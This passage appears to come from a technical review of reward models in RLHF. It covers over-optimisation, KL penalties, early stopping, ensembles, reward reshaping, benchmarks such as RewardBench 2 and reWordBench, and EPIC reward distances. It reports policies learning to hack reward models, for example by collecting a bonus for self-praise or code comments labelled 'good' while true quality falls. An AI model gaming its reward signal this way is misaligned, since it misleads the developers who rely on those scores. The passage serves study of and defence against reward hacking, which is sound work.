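In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. On a test of health questions, the original policy scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with this bonus lowered it to 36.1. On instructions, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

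In the runs where the policy exploited the bonus, it began doing so between steps 68 and 478. It usually began sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced both together. In the two runs without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover. Seeing no hacking early in training is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. But the experiment doesn't show how often hacking happens with ordinary judges, because the researchers chose the biases and made the bonus large.

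### KL penalties and early stopping

Most developers limit over-optimisation with a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, they found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The team warns that these results may depend heavily on the training settings.

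A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with one judge. The policy's gold rating peaked at about 380 with the strongest penalty, 0.1, and at 1,122 with the weakest, 0.002. The best penalty strength could differ in other settings. The penalty counts harmless changes of wording as well as harmful ones.

Early stopping works well if the developer knows when the true reward peaks. The developer can't tell this from the proxy score, which is usually still rising at that point. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO when its loss on unseen comparisons was lowest did not select the best version of the policy. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward also had little or no relation to the win rate.

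A stopping point from one training run may not suit the next. With reasoning judges of the same size, Raychev and colleagues' largest policy peaked at around step 130 and a policy half its size at around step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended, at about step 460. The safest approach is to have people compare versions of the policy during training, which is expensive but measures human preference directly.

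Those judgements can also be used to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold reward from reinforcement learning. With β at 0.2 and d at 4, four rounds instead of one would add about 1.1. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first one was near the original.

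### Ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble is a practical form of pessimism that combines the scores of several reward models cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. Suppose each of three reward models overrates 10% of fabrications. If their mistakes are independent, all three overrate only 0.1% of fabrications. If the mistakes come from a shared base model or shared training data, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the ensemble would be no better than a single model.

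Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Barla and colleagues applied the idea to DPO. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate policy on each. In the combined policy, a response's probability depends on the lowest probability that any of the separate policies gives it, so responses that are likely under all of them are favoured. With three policies for a Llama model and two for each of two smaller models, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of dropping. At its best point, PEPO beat the original Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation.

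Adding members eventually made PEPO worse because each one learned from fewer comparisons. PEPO also has to run every member to generate a response, and it doesn't produce a single network that a developer could train further. The members all start from the same language model, so the method offers little protection against errors that come from that model.

Weight averaging merges several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, and averaging should dilute errors that only one of them had learned. Errors that they all share would remain. Merging also discards the disagreement between models, which in an ensemble can indicate that a score is unreliable.

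### Reshaping the reward

Developers can also transform the reward before using it to train the policy. Passing it through the sigmoid function, for example, keeps it between 0 and 1. Raising a response's original reward from 0 to 1 then adds 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, so training puts little pressure on the policy to increase a score that is already high. Limiting the reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, because no response can have an enormous score.

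The sigmoid preserves the order of the responses, so it doesn't change which one best-of-n picks. Reinforcement learning can still go wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of 0.1, the best policy can multiply the probability of a top-scoring fabrication, relative to that of a lowest-scoring response, by up to 22,000. Adding a new term to the reward, such as a length penalty, changes the order, but it can replace one bias with another.

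Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the reward can misrepresent what people want. Their example is a stock-trading system, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

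## Testing a reward model before it is used

The most reliable way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the result, but this is slow and expensive. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each reinforcement learning run took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark took about eight minutes. Quick tests like this one are good at exposing bad reward models but much less reliable for choosing among decent ones.

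### Accuracy benchmarks

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These categories cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not been used to test reward models before.

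Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, where the best models had passed 95%. Some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model that ranks it above any single wrong answer 95% of the time would rank it above all three only 86% of the time if its errors were independent. The best reward model in the paper, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions.

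Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models can detect small errors without being swayed by style. In most categories GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model can't succeed by favouring the response from the stronger language model. One wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat differs from the right one only in naming "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

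Each response also comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The reward model with the best average picked the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 50% for guessing. RMGAP tests whether a reward model adapts to preferences stated in the prompt, which neither of these benchmarks does.

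### How well accuracy predicts results

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics and code. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87. The responses came from an early version of Tulu 3, an open model from Ai2. The team chose this weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation is therefore probably lower for stronger policies, which are the ones developers most want to improve.

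The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. The team trained the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models. Its average task score before this training was 54.1. The best-of-16 and reinforcement learning columns below show averages over different sets of tasks, so scores should only be compared within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
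|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models. Among the nine in the first row, however, a 19-point difference on the benchmark had almost no effect on the policy. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses, yet they barely improved the policy in reinforcement learning. One of them had the same training data and settings as a Tulu-based model. The Llama-based model scored 72.9 on the benchmark and the Tulu-based model 67.9, but their policies reached 54.5 and 60.4 respectively.

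Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training alone seems to be enough to cause the problem. But the team tried only one alternative to Tulu, and the problem did not show up on the other benchmarks they checked. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

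Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with different reward models. They used each of nine reward models that did well on the first RewardBench to choose between Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users. Five of the policies scored above the original Llama and four slightly below it. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, so people would choose the best one's answer over the worst one's about 56% of the time.

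Among these nine reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were correlated with worse policies. But all nine scored high, and the small differences between them could reflect how closely each developer had tuned its model to the benchmark, so this doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Sharing a base model with the policy did not guarantee success either. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B left the policy no better, while one built on InternLM2, from a different model family, improved it.

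Frick and colleagues turned their tests into a benchmark called PPE. The best predictor of the human votes was a reward model's accuracy on real users' choices between chatbot responses, especially in the categories where the model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area, however good the average is. The correlation reached 0.80, but with only nine reward models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95. The team also compared many predictors on the same nine models, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

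The evidence for RM-Bench is more limited. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with reinforcement learning results, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench, but the experiment used only four reward models.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

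the average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² over the policy's own responses y

where r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on that prompt. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for each response, an update changes that parameter in proportion to

π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the second factor is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes.

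Here is an example with two reward models.

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.70 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while model 2 makes one mistake, ranking gibberish above mediocre answers. But model 2 is better for training a policy that writes excellent and mediocre answers equally often and never writes gibberish, because its rewards for that policy's answers have a variance of 0.0625, compared with 0.0001 for model 1. Model 1 is better for a policy that mostly writes gibberish, because model 2 would discourage it from writing mediocre answers instead. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and a benchmark that ignores the policy can't identify it.

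Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, though only for the simple kind of policy above. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a higher-variance proxy sometimes produced better policies than training with the true reward.

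Developers can measure reward variance without human labels by scoring several of the policy's responses to each training prompt. To compare reward models, they first need to put the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, since one that gives fabrications its top score may also have high variance.

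### Rewriting the same answers

Another test is to change the wording of the responses and check that the ranking stays the same. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote pairs from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, and tested ten of that benchmark's top reward models.

Paraphrasing lowered one Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 75%. In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution had its answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading, so a reward model could score well by preferring boxes. Swapping the two formats lowered the same Skywork model's accuracy on mathematics from 95% to 73%, but did not affect a model built on InternLM2.

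The largest drops in accuracy came from a change to computer code. The researchers added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the incorrect one. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet eight of the ten reward models fell below 50%, the level of guessing, and one fell to 10%. A policy could easily learn to praise its own code, so this danger is realistic. Some of the other rewrites, such as putting the prompt into a cipher, are less realistic.

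To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one on ratings with an extra term in the loss:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of the response y, and α was 10. The extra term penalises any difference between the two scores, much as a tie label does for a counterfactual pair.

On the harder chat questions, rewriting lowered this model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a model trained without the extra term. More than half of that improvement came from the robust model's lower accuracy on the original questions (66.4%, compared with 70.6%). Its accuracy on the rewritten questions was only slightly higher (57.7%, compared with 54.1%). The benefit extended to kinds of rewriting not seen in training. When the team used the two reward models to select responses, or to fine-tune a policy on the selected responses,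 a language model judge preferred the robust model's results up to 59% of the time.

### Testing on other preference datasets

Rewriting keeps the original question and judgement. A harder test uses comparisons that another team collected, with different prompts, writers and instructions. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. This setting imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small Llama model learned from a dataset's own labels, then labelled new pairs to train a larger one.

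The table shows accuracy on three datasets about helpfulness when all the training data came from HelpSteer3.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large, small model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

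On HelpSteer3, the large model outperformed the small model that had labeled its training data, but on Anthropic's data it did little better than guessing. Across all the pairs of datasets in the study, a large model trained on one dataset's original labels scored 5.2 points lower on a second dataset than a model trained on that second dataset. Training on the small model's labels instead lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. Weak labels were therefore not the main cause, and ordinary reward models, which are trained on original labels, have most of the same problem.

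A low score on another dataset doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong, because the datasets may reflect different standards. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback. Testing on another dataset is most informative when its labellers had instructions similar to the developer's own.

The last row of the table shows the team's remedy, anchoring, which adds a penalty during training when the network's final hidden representations move away from those of the original language model. It usually helped, but with Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 it lowered accuracy on Anthropic's data from 59.4% to 56.8%. Anchoring also helped when Le and colleagues used the reward models to select the best of four responses, but they did not use the models in reinforcement learning.

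### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In a simulator, the developer may know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this comparison can reveal more than training a policy. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A robot trained on it correctly goes to A, but if someone later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, the worst place.

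A direct comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy. Two reward functions always lead to the same best policies if

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the action a takes the agent from situation s to situation s′, λ is any positive number, and Φ is any function of the situation. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Φ terms, known as potential shaping, cancel along a path except at its two ends. The grid example from earlier fits this formula with γ = 1. Scoring steps towards the goal 0 and steps away −2, instead of −1 for both, is the same as setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal.

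Their measure, called EPIC, first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random situations. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

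For a language model that gives one response per prompt, shaping only adds the same constant to every score for a prompt. The developer can remove that constant by subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation.

The result can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. Suppose a proxy matches the true reward on ordinary responses, whose rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but gives fabrications a reward of 3 instead of −3. If one response in 1,000 is a fabrication, the distance is 0.09. If the policy learns to fabricate half the time, the distance on its new responses is 0.90. In their own experiments, Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results over a range of distributions, and they recommend one that covers every realistic step.

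They also prove an upper limit on the true reward lost by following the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is a coverage coefficient like the one in the section on coverage. In the fabrication example, K would be at least 500. Even with perfect coverage, the limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and D is 0.1, the limit allows a loss of 160 when the largest possible loss is 200. A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a loss that is small relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound.

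To remove shaping, EPIC draws situations at random, so it evaluates the learned reward on impossible steps, such as a robot arm jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these steps lie outside the training distribution, so the learned rewards for them are inaccurate. EPIC also fails to detect a constant added to the reward at every step, unless the coverage distribution includes steps after the task has ended.

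### A practical order of tests

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first and to drop a reward model as soon as it fails badly.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy on new human comparisons, by category | A reward model that has not learned the preference or is weak at one kind of task | Errors on responses unlike those in the test |
| 2. Rewritten responses and mismatched styles | Heavy reliance on the features that were varied | Reliance on any other feature |
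| 3. Comparisons from other datasets | A reward model that only works on one team's data | Errors that the datasets share |
| 4. Scores and some human labels for the policy's own responses | Slow learning, and poor accuracy where training starts | Errors on responses that are still rare |
| 5. Best-of-n with increasing n, judged by people or automatic checks | Flaws that selection brings out | Flaws in responses the policy almost never gives |
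| 6. A short run of reinforcement learning, judged the same way | A poor match between reward model and policy, and early over-optimisation | Flaws that appear only in longer training |

If the true reward is known, the developer can calculate EPIC distances under several coverage distributions before the fourth test. The feeding robot's reward model would have passed the first test. The first four tests can't confirm that a bias is gone, because of the theorem on fixed test sets.

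The fifth test needs a large n, because best-of-16 will rarely turn up a flaw that appears in only one response in 1,000. The sixth test should use the developer's own policy and training prompts, because the Llama-based reward models did well at best-of-16 and failed only in reinforcement learning.
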